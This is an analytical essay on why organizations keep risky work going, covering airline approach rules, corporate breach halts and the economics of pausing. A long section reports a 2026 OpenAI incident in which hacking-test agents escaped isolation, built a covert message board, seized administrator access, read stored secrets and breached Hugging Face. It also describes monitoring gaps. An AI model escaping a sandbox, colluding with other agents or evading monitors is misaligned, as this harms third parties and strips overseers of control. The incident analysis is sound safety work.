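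Blajev and Curtis recommend alarms that automatically announce an unstable approach, because an alarm doesn't depend on a junior pilot's willingness to challenge a captain. They also want managers to set compliance targets and to follow up on every unstable landing without punishing the crew. These proposals fit what the pilots reported, but they are not results from a trial.

Many managers were unaware there was a problem. Of 128 who answered a separate survey, fewer than half estimated their own airline's compliance, and their estimates averaged 34 percent, more than ten times the industry rate. Managers who had reported figures close to the industry rate, taken from their airline's flight data, were more worried about compliance. Most of the managers invited did not complete the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the issue, so awareness across the industry could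 be even lower.

Pilots have a reasonable argument for continuing an unstable approach. Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, while crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If a rule requires experienced people to stop in many cases they consider safe, they learn to disregard it, and they may then disregard it in dangerous cases too. Blajev and Curtis therefore suggest revising the limits and allowing some variation if the crew agrees on it before the descent begins. For example, a crew might allow ten seconds to touch down on a long, dry runway instead of the usual seven, but no extra time on a short, wet one.

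Writing down a threshold in advance is therefore not enough to make people stop. The airlines had done that, but they let crews reassess the danger at the moment when landing was easiest to justify, and many managers didn't check what happened next.

### Staying with the plan

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to keep to a plan after the conditions that justified it have changed. Pilots call it "press-on-itis". Blajev and Curtis report that a foundation task force found it in 42 percent of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. Like most research on normalized deviance, the analysis covered only cases that had gone wrong, so the figure doesn't show how much the bias raises the risk of an accident.

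Escalation of commitment is the related tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, business students played executives dividing research money between two parts of a company. They gave more to a part that was doing badly if they had picked it themselves in an earlier round. But J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues found little sign of this tendency in similar experiments on advertising and product-design decisions, reported in *Escalation Bias* (1993).

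Someone who approved a risky project may find a reason to continue whether the last test went well or badly, because the near-miss effect follows outcomes that look good and escalation follows outcomes that look bad. This is an argument for having someone who did not approve the work decide whether to stop, although none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

### Near misses in cybersecurity

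Researchers have done few tests of the near-miss effect in cybersecurity, and the clearest one suggests the opposite. *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* reports two experiments, the first of which varied whether people had a previous near miss in mind and whether their choices were described as gains or losses. When the choices were described as gains, a near miss made people significantly more likely to pick the safer option. The near miss may have reminded them of their vulnerability, which would fit what Tinsley and colleagues found, but the experiment doesn't settle that. It also tested individual choices in hypothetical dilemmas, which differ greatly from a security team's decision about whether to shut down a profitable system.

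Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a near miss in cybersecurity. In *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real propose four categories, based partly on whether a person or a system intervened. They start from attacks that were stopped just in time and treat many of these as successes to learn from, whereas Dillon and Tinsley's definition requires chance to have played a part. The difference matters when a company reviews a blocked intrusion, because it has some evidence that its defenses work if a monitoring system caught the intruder as designed, but evidence that they don't if an engineer happened to look at the right log.

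## What do technology companies do after a breach, and what does it cost them?

The six cases below range from companies that carried on almost as usual to one that closed its factories. All six are famous, so they can't show how often companies stop, but they let us compare what each company knew with what it halted.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Who decided | Chosen or forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
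| DigiNotar, 2011 | At first, little beyond the false certificates it had found | Six weeks passed before outsiders stepped in | Management, then the Dutch government | Carried on by choice, closed by force |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Use of the stolen key | Permanent | Management | Containment only |
| Binance, 2026 | Withdrawals and, at first, deposits | Just over two days for withdrawals | Management | Chosen |
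| Microsoft, 2002 | Most new work on Windows | About two months | Senior management | Chosen |
| Okta, 2023 | Most product launches | About 90 days | Executive team | Chosen |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Car production | More than five weeks | Management | Chosen at first, then forced |

### DigiNotar carries on

Before a browser sends a password to Google, it checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to Google. Anyone who can issue false certificates can pose as the site and read what people send. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, was one of the firms whose certificates browsers accepted, and the Dutch government relied on it for services such as vehicle registration.

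According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. On July 19, a routine check found certificates that were missing from the company's records. DigiNotar formed a response team and revoked the ones it had identified. Staff found more the next day, along with a message from the intruder, and still more on July 27. On July 28, they discovered that a computer in Iran had checked whether one of the false certificates was valid. At the end of the month, they believed they had contained the incident.

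Staff had now found new false certificates on three separate days, which was good reason to suspect there were more. They had missed at least one, for google.com. Somebody used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, until a Gmail user there posted a browser warning on a public forum on August 28. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, after the Dutch government's computer emergency team contacted the company. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran.

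According to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, DigiNotar had not immediately reported the attack to its customers or the authorities. (Uber went further after a breach in 2016, which it concealed for a year.)

On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server that browsers contact to check whether a certificate is still valid, so that it rejected any certificate missing from the company's records. Making this change in July might have protected the people in Iran. Fox-IT counted the victims from their browsers' checks of the false Google certificate on that server, and after the change the server would have rejected the certificate in many of those checks. Halting the issue of new certificates in July would not alone have protected them, because the intruder already had the false ones.

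The change would have cost DigiNotar little, and so would closing its website certificate business. VASCO, its American parent company, said the business had brought in less than €100,000 in the first half of 2011. Telling the browser makers about the breach was riskier, since they might have stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those it sold for other purposes. They stopped trusting them all anyway in September, once the scale of the breach was public. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's operations on September 3, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

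Even then, the Dutch tax administration kept using DigiNotar certificates after adding security measures and accepting the remaining risk. Fox-IT left two systems unexamined because the tax administration could not do without them.

### Microsoft closes the hole

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They signed in with credentials they forged using a cryptographic key Microsoft made in 2016. The US State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15 and told Microsoft the next day. It could do so because it paid for a premium service with more detailed logs.

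On June 26, Microsoft realized that the intruders were using its own key. By July 3 it had disabled the key, replaced others, and fixed the flaw that let a key for consumer accounts open business and government ones. Microsoft concluded that these steps had contained the intrusion, because the hackers almost immediately went back to sending deceptive emails to regain access. But the company did not know how they had obtained the key. It drew up 46 theories and was still investigating them nine months later.

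The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and private experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. As part of its evidence, the board cited Microsoft's decision in 2021 to stop replacing its consumer signing keys. Microsoft had replaced them by hand until a replacement caused a major outage that year, and it stopped to keep its service running. It had no automatic system to replace the keys and no alarm for keys that were too old. The 2016 key, which Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021, therefore still worked in 2023.

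The board also objected to what Microsoft told the public. In a September 2023 post, the company wrote that the key had probably leaked in a file recording the memory of a crashed program. It soon realized it had no evidence of this, and admitted this to the board in November. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. In the meantime, customers deciding whether to rely on Microsoft thought it had found and dealt with the cause.

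The board recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider prioritizing security over new features "until substantial security improvements have been made". The recommendation wasn't binding, and it lacked a proper restart condition because the board didn't define "substantial" or say who would judge it. In May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to choose security when it conflicted with other priorities, including new features. Microsoft didn't announce a general pause. Its revenue grew 16 percent in the financial year ending June 2024, so any customers it lost over the breach didn't visibly slow its growth.

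### Binance freezes withdrawals

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion to hackers on October 29, 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group. Binance announced in its *Security Incident Update*, published early on October 30, that it had temporarily suspended deposits and withdrawals while it completed security checks. It did not list trading among the suspended services.

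The next day, EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reported that Binance had paused withdrawals while deposits and unaffected services continued. The company's own notice is better evidence of how it first handled deposits, which it may have restored by the time of the later report. Neither account describes a halt to trading.

Binance kept withdrawals frozen for more than two days and resumed them on the morning of November 1, according to AsiaOne's *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026), a Reuters story. Customers then withdrew a net $4.72 billion, about 3 percent of the assets on the platform. The freeze gave Binance time to look for other ways the thieves could take money. It also protected the company from customer withdrawals in the first hours of alarm, whether or not it intended to do so. On October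 31 Binance was still investigating how the attack happened. It had identified further points of entry but had not announced a root cause. Binance would resume withdrawals only if its security checks went well, and it judged those checks itself.

The freeze came too late to save most of the stolen money. EconoTimes, citing the analysis firm TRM Labs, reported that most of the transfers took place within about 20 minutes. The issuers of some of the stolen currencies did more than Binance could to limit the loss, freezing about half of the total. Binance promised to cover customers' losses from its own funds, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent a second theft.

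### Halts that companies chose

On January 15, 2002, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through computers running Microsoft software, Bill Gates emailed all of the company's employees. He wrote that when choosing between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Cyber Safety Review Board quoted the email 22 years later and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from that principle.

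After Gates's email, his managers had about 8,500 people who worked on Windows stop most new development, starting that February. They took security training, reviewed existing code and fixed what they found, according to *Inside the Windows Security Push* (2003), by Michael Howard and Steve Lipner, two Microsoft security managers. Microsoft had planned for one month and took about two. It put the cost at roughly $100 million, or about $12,000 per person, so the figure probably covers wages and little of what Microsoft lost by releasing its next server system later.

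Microsoft's own count suggests that the work helped. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) reports that the company issued 62 serious security bulletins in the first year of Windows 2000 and 24 in the first year of Windows Server 2003. But the two products also differed in other ways, including how many features Microsoft switched on by default. The reviewers also missed flaws, and the one that the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003 was present in Windows Server 2003 as well as in earlier versions. The halt was a response to attacks on Microsoft's customers rather than to an intruder in its own network.

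Okta, which manages employee logins for other companies, halted work after a breach of its own. In the autumn of 2023, an intruder got into the system where customers sent files to its support staff. Okta (2023) admitted in its root-cause report that it investigated for 14 days without noticing the suspicious downloads, because its staff were checking the log entries created when someone opens a file through a support case. The intruder had gone directly to a list of files, which created a different kind of entry. On October 13, a customer, BeyondTrust, gave Okta a clue that redirected the search, and Okta disclosed the breach a week later.

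Okta's executive team paused product development for 90 days from early November, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The public learned of the pause on November 29, the day Okta revealed that the breach had affected far more customers than it had first reported. Okta called the effort "Program Bedrock", according to CRN's *Okta’s 90-Day Delay On Product Releases Is A ‘Critical’ Step*.

Accounts differ on what Okta stopped. Computer Weekly's *Okta doubles down on cyber in wake of high-profile breaches* reported that the company suspended all functional development of its products. On an investor call (Okta, 2023), chief executive Todd McKinnon gave a narrower account, saying that the features presented at Okta's October conference would launch about 90 days late. The one exception was a product for controlling access to sensitive systems, which went on sale that week. McKinnon said that attackers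 were targeting the console customers use to administer Okta and that the new product would help protect it, so there was a security argument for the exception as well as a commercial one. Okta's login service and sales team kept working throughout.

The halt gave Okta's staff time for work they already knew they needed to do. McKinnon told Axios that the company used the 90 days partly to start security upgrades it had put off (*Okta introduces new security plan after October cyberattack*, 2024). "Most of the time, it's not a question of not knowing what to do," he said. The Cyber Safety Review Board's advice to Microsoft had a similar purpose, to keep new features from competing with security for staff and money. Such a halt can be useful even if writing new features does no harm in itself.

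Okta decided in advance how long its pause would last but announced no test it had to pass before launches resumed. A fixed length is easier to announce to investors, but they can't infer from it whether the company will be secure when the pause ends. Some software companies instead use a measurable trigger, such as an error budget, and freeze new releases when a service has failed too often.

### A halt that became unavoidable

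Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, discovered an intrusion at the end of August 2025 and shut down its own computer systems to limit the damage. Its factories could not build cars without them, and JLR had to make sure the systems were clean before switching them back on. It began restarting production in stages on October 8.

JLR reported a pre-tax loss of £485 million for the quarter that ended in September, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. It attributed £196 million of exceptional costs directly to the attack. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated in October 2025 that the incident had cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations. Many were suppliers that had no part in JLR's decision and could not sell to it while its factories were closed. The government guaranteed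 a £1.5 billion loan to keep the supply chain going.

Colonial's shutdown in 2021 and the Irish health service's a week later both began with staff switching systems off before they knew how far an intruder had got. Each attack was disrupting the organization's own work or was about to. At DigiNotar and Microsoft, the intruders harmed other people but left the service running, which let both companies carry on as usual. Okta was in the same position and did stop, though after a customer had helped expose the problem and the press had covered it widely.

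### What breaches cost the companies

To measure the effect of a breach on a company's value, economists usually use an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and then compare its actual return around the announcement with the return they would have expected:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Suppose α is 0 and β is 1. If the share falls 5 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, its abnormal return is −4 percent. The sum of the abnormal returns over a few days estimates what investors expect the breach to cost shareholders.

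The best-known studies are now mainly of historical interest. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) examined 43 breaches from 1995 to 2000. It found that companies lost about 5 percent of their market value when the intruder had reached confidential information, and found no significant effect otherwise. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) examined 66 breaches from 1996 to 2001 and found that companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days. Both samples are small and come from a period when internet companies' shares were unusually volatile.

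Later research found smaller effects. In *What Is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), Kamiya, Kang and colleagues studied attacks on American companies from 2005 to 2017. A company whose customers' financial information was exposed lost about 1.1 percent of its market value, and its sales growth slowed. They found no significant loss when an attack exposed no such information. Individual companies can lose much more, as Okta did when its shares fell by more than 11 percent on the day it disclosed its breach.

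Direct costs are also modest for most companies. Sasha Romanosky of RAND analyzed about 12,000 incidents for *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016) and found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of its annual revenue. Newer figures are higher. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, reported in its 2025 *Information Risk Insights Study* that the median loss had grown about fifteenfold in fifteen years, to nearly $3 million. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* put the average cost at $4.44 million worldwide, based on interviews at 600 breached organizations.

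These figures measure different things. IBM averages the costs of organizations that agreed to take part and leaves out the largest breaches. Cyentia relies on losses that became public, which are likely to be more serious. Both sell security products and services, or work closely with companies that do. But even the highest of these figures would be a minor expense for a large technology company, and a 90-day halt could easily cost more.

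A few breaches cost far more than the typical one, as Binance's did, and a company deciding whether to stop needs to consider those as well as the median. Its accounts usually won't show what stopping would cost. On the November call, Okta's finance chief said that business had slowed somewhat in the last days of the quarter, after the breach became public. The company forecast revenue growth of about 10 percent for the following financial year, down from 21 percent, and cited both the economy and the breach. Actual growth was 15 percent. Neither the forecast nor the result separates the effect of the breach from that of the economy, or shows what the delayed launches cost.

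All of these studies measure losses to the company or its shareholders. The companies' costs exclude harm to others, such as the people in Iran whose email was exposed in the DigiNotar breach and the State Department, which had roughly 60,000 emails stolen in the Microsoft breach.

### When a halt pays

Suppose a halt costs C and has probability p of averting a loss of L. On average it saves p × L, so it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. As an invented example, suppose a company can halt a project for $50 million, and doing so has a 5 percent chance of averting a $2 billion loss. The expected saving is 0.05 × $2 billion, or $100 million, which is twice the cost. The company should therefore halt the project if everyone's losses are counted, not just its own.

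But the company may count only its own losses. If it bears a share s of the total loss, stopping benefits the company only when p × s × L is greater than C.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Expected saving to the company | Expected saving to everyone | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100 million | $100 million | Halt |
| Half | $50 million | $100 million | No difference |
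| One fifth | $20 million | $100 million | Carry on |

The danger in the last row is the same as in the first, and the managers may fully understand it. Counting only the company's own costs, they could justify the halt only if they thought it had more than a 12.5 percent chance of averting the loss. A 2.5 percent chance would be enough if they counted everyone's losses.

Making the company legally responsible for the whole loss would narrow this gap but might not close it, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, analyzed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the company in the example is worth $300 million, it can expect to save at most 5 percent of that, or $15 million, by stopping, however large the harm to others. VASCO had bought DigiNotar for about $13 million a few months before the breach. Bankruptcy wiped out DigiNotar,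 but $13 million is tiny compared with the harm that interception could have done to hundreds of thousands of people under a government that jails its critics.

Others can bear part of the cost of a halt too. Suppose the pause in the example also cost suppliers $80 million. The total cost would be $130 million, more than the expected saving of $100 million, so carrying on would be better overall. But a company that bore the whole loss from a breach and ignored its suppliers' losses would still stop. JLR's suppliers were in a similar position, although JLR may have had no safe way to keep its factories open. Fewer outsiders depend on an AI lab's training of an unreleased model, so the lab bears more of the cost of pausing it.

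The hardest part is usually estimating p, the chance that the halt itself prevents the loss. This can be much lower than the chance that a loss will occur. Binance's freeze could do nothing about money that had already gone. Companies also have to make the estimate when they know least. Microsoft could not say how likely another key theft was, because it did not know how the first had happened.

A short halt can help with this, because it gives investigators time to find out whether a longer one is necessary. For the company that bears one fifth of the loss, or $400 million, the full pause is a bad bargain, because it costs $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. But if a one-week stop costs $4 million and is certain to reveal whether the danger is real, there is a 95 percent chance that the company finds no danger and resumes work having lost $4 million. There is a 5 percent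 chance that it finds the danger is real and goes on to the full pause, spending another $50 million to avoid losing $400 million. The expected gain is 0.05 × $350 million − $4 million, or $13.5 million, so even a company that ignores most of the harm to others can do better by stopping for a week. This assumes that the investigation finds the truth in that week, but Okta's staff spent their first two weeks looking at the wrong log entries.

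## Why did OpenAI keep its tests running after the first warnings?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had at least three chances to make a short stop like this before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Each time, the work continued or resumed within days. Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from a technical report and a shorter post that OpenAI published on August 26.

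The July tests used ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents, which are copies of a model that act through software tools. It intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet, but agents could install software from a package service on OpenAI's research network. During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on that service, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

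| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they decided | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | No decision on record | Training and testing |
| June 27 | On-call responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and found the message board | They advised that the test did not need to stop | The test |
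| July 5 | Responders found an administrator-level compromise of the package service | To take the service offline, rebuild it and close the known route | Other research, as far as the record shows |
| July 7 | Nothing new on record | To resume hacking tests | The tests, with a rebuilt package service |
| July 11–13 | Nothing | Nothing | The tests, while agents breached Hugging Face |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement of a breach | To ask, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data | The tests |
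| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts | To stop the active ExploitGym runs | Other work with the same models |
| July 20–21 | Evidence that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face | To block ExploitGym, tell Hugging Face and then tell the public | Some work with the same models |
| July 23–25 | More findings from the investigation | To shut down the main model and others derived from it | Work with other models |

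### From late May to the restart

OpenAI doesn't name the team that noticed the agents in late May, or say whom the team told or whether anyone considered stopping. Training continued into June. The models in training included an unreleased research model that later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs afterwards, it found that the more serious kinds of forbidden communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during training.

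OpenAI thinks the training reinforced this behavior and probably made the agents more likely to set up a message board in the July tests. Continuing may therefore have been worse than leaving a fault unrepaired, because the extra training may have made the model better at getting around its limits. When NASA kept flying the shuttle, the extra flights didn't make foam come off the fuel tank more easily.

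On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service to post messages to one another and to reach other parts of the network, so they knew the agents were no longer isolated from one another. They still advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the on-call staff "determined" this, but OpenAI says they "advised" it, so someone more senior may have made the decision.

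The responders also didn't know how far the breach had gone. Agents had gained administrator control of the package service the day before, and OpenAI reports no sign that anyone discovered this until July 5.

Staff discovered the intrusion only after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the package service late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, they found an unauthorized user and other changes that pointed to an intruder with administrator powers. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route to administrator control. A rebuilt service was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. On July 6, OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw.

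That response would have been good for an ordinary break-in, but staff had fixed only the weakness they knew about, much as DigiNotar revoked only the false certificates it had found. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents had reached the internet again by 12:06 a.m. UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon.

OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what evidence was required first. It also doesn't say whether anyone chose to suspend the tests. They may have stopped only because the package service was down, in which case the record includes no deliberate halt before July 19.

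### The breach and the shutdown

Between July 11 and 13, agents in the resumed tests broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 700 agents in the attack. The three are outside researchers from METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them access to its records.

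OpenAI started more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of these agents joined the message board. No decision at OpenAI ended the intrusion. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. A large share of the runs had already ended by then, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). When Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

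OpenAI found out through a separate break-in to its own network. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents gained administrator control of a research computing cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

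On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the network name of OpenAI's package service while investigating. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running the same day and disclosed its involvement on July 21. OpenAI researchers first publicly described the earlier compromise of the company's test systems at a security conference on August 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

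OpenAI took longer to halt work on the model itself. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family and had locked away its weights. OpenAI says all training and use of the model and its derivatives ended on July 25, five days after it linked its agents to Hugging Face. On July 29 it found one more version from the same family and shut that down too. It also paused training more widely alongside these steps.

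### How OpenAI explains it

OpenAI accepts that it handled the early signs badly, but its wording varies. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post published the same day that they "should have". Only the second wording admits that an earlier response was the right one. OpenAI included the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" in both statements, but the responders on June 27 didn't need hindsight to see that agents were communicating across a barrier meant to separate them.

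The post blames weak escalation, among other things. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

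That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make its monitoring better at detecting this kind of behavior. An alert also doesn't guarantee that tests will stop, since they continued after the June 27 alert.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own timeline makes this explanation hard to accept. During training in May, agents had already faced tasks they could not complete, written to one another and reached the internet without permission. Impossible tasks weren't rare in ExploitGym either. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

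OpenAI has explained much less about why people decided as they did. It limited the technical report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how staff respond when a model misbehaves in training or testing.

### Who knew what

The best-supported explanation is a split in knowledge, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. One team saw the message board in late May, and on-call responders saw it on June 27, but the leaders handling the July 5 compromise didn't know it existed. At least part of the gap was within incident response itself, since the responders who investigated the June alert already knew about the board. OpenAI doesn't say whether they wrote down what they had found, or whether anyone checked in July.

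June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, and July 5 was the day after a national holiday. The people on call may have had less chance to consult researchers who knew the models. This is only a guess based on the calendar, since OpenAI doesn't discuss it.

The decision to restart might have been different if the people making it had known that agents had been sharing ways to reach the internet since May. Someone who knew only about the compromised service would have thought that closing the flaw solved the problem, rather than that it closed one route among many.

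Still, the split can't fully explain why the tests continued. The repairs of July 5 and 6 restricted what agents could do, so responders presumably suspected that agents were behind the compromise. If they did, they had reason to question a quick restart even without knowing about the message board. And on June 27, the responders could see the alert, the test and the board.

### No name for what they saw

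OpenAI's incident categories may help explain the June advice. The company acknowledges that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now writing rules that will require escalation when, for example, agents try to get around a boundary or coordinate without permission. Agents had done both by late May, but OpenAI describes no rule from that time that made either a reason to stop.

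On July 5, by contrast, staff found an unauthorized administrator account, which any security team would recognize as an intrusion, and acted within hours. The June alert also began as an ordinary security matter. But responders might expect network scanning near a hacking test, so tracing the alert to ExploitGym may have reassured them.

OpenAI hasn't published how often its hacking tests set off alerts. If alerts came every week, the advice is easier to understand, and a rule to stop at every alert might have worked no better than the airlines' rule on unstable approaches. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted later would probably have required the June responders to pause the test, but only if someone had rated the alert among the most severe.

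### Had the warnings become normal?

That kind of reassurance could have been a step toward normalization, but there is little evidence for the whole pattern. OpenAI's standard was that the agents should be isolated, and the agents violated it. On June 27, responders arguably accepted one violation, but the record contains no later decision that relied on that acceptance. The leaders handling the incident just before the July 7 restart had not heard of the message board, so they can't have come to regard it as normal.

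Several people at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. If researchers knew this at the time and stopped worrying, the case for normalization would be much stronger. But the people who reported it were speaking after the attack and may have learned it from the investigation.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, has made a broader criticism since resigning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays part of his Atlantic essay, in which he wrote that the company looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". The repair and restart in early July fit that description. However, a company can have a policy of patching problems and carrying on even when its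 staff are well aware of the danger, so his criticism doesn't establish normalization either.

### Authority and schedules

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who may stop a test run and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that its staff were unsure who could stop a test. The word "advised" also fits this explanation. But in its account of these weeks, OpenAI doesn't mention anyone who tried to stop a test and couldn't. Responders took a shared service offline on July 5 and stopped test runs on July 19, and OpenAI reports no dispute over their right to do either.

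OpenAI may also have lacked the tools to stop the tests quickly. It is still building a system that can find and halt every run of a given test. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19 but didn't fully block new ones until the following day.

OpenAI's report doesn't address schedule pressure, so the evidence for it comes from the press. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, reports that executives told two employees who had raised concerns months earlier that tests had to move quickly for models to come out on time. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had used "increasingly aggressive training methods" in its race with Anthropic.

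These reports make it plausible that OpenAI was in a hurry, but they don't connect a deadline to the June advice or the July restart. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model that drove the attack, although the tests also covered GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. OpenAI may have restarted within two days because it was under pressure, or because it believed it had fixed the problem.

### Would stopping have helped?

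Ending the single run on June 27 might have achieved little, because other runs used the same package service and the research model would have kept whatever behaviors it had learned in training. The tests stopped for a time in early July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

A condition for restarting the tests could have helped more. OpenAI might have required someone to try to break the isolation and show that agents could no longer reach the internet or one another. No such check could have ruled out every unknown flaw, and the agents later used flaws that nobody had reported before. But a team that knew the history would at least have had a reason to look for other routes, or to monitor the agents closely when the tests resumed. The drawback would have been a delay to internal tests.

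### What the outside inquiry could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them much fuller records.

They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself encouraged misbehavior. None of the questions was about decisions by OpenAI's staff. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated, and how the agents' behavior had developed in training.

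OpenAI also limited the review to a narrow period, June 26 to July 13, which left out both the first sightings in May and the shutdown. The period included June 27, July 5 and July 7, but nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

The evidence on the agents' behavior is extensive. The team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The team found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI.

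OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting in investigators had influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

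They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but the published account of why the tests continued is OpenAI's own. Any written record of the June 27 advice, or of who approved the July 7 restart, would clarify much that is still unclear. State investigators may see such records first. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, as Sabin reported.

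## When AI labs have paused, what stopped and what continued?

OpenAI stopped much more after the July breach than before it, and Anthropic also paused some work that summer. The table lists eight pauses and delays between June and November 2026. The companies chose seven, some of which overlapped, and the US government ordered the other.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration | Who decided | Restart condition | When the public learned |
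|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, June | National security concerns | Use of both models | Not stated | From June to about the start of July | White House | Government's agreement | By July 8 |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Unexpected failures in internal use | Staff access to the model | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI | New tests and monitoring | July 20, after limited access had resumed |
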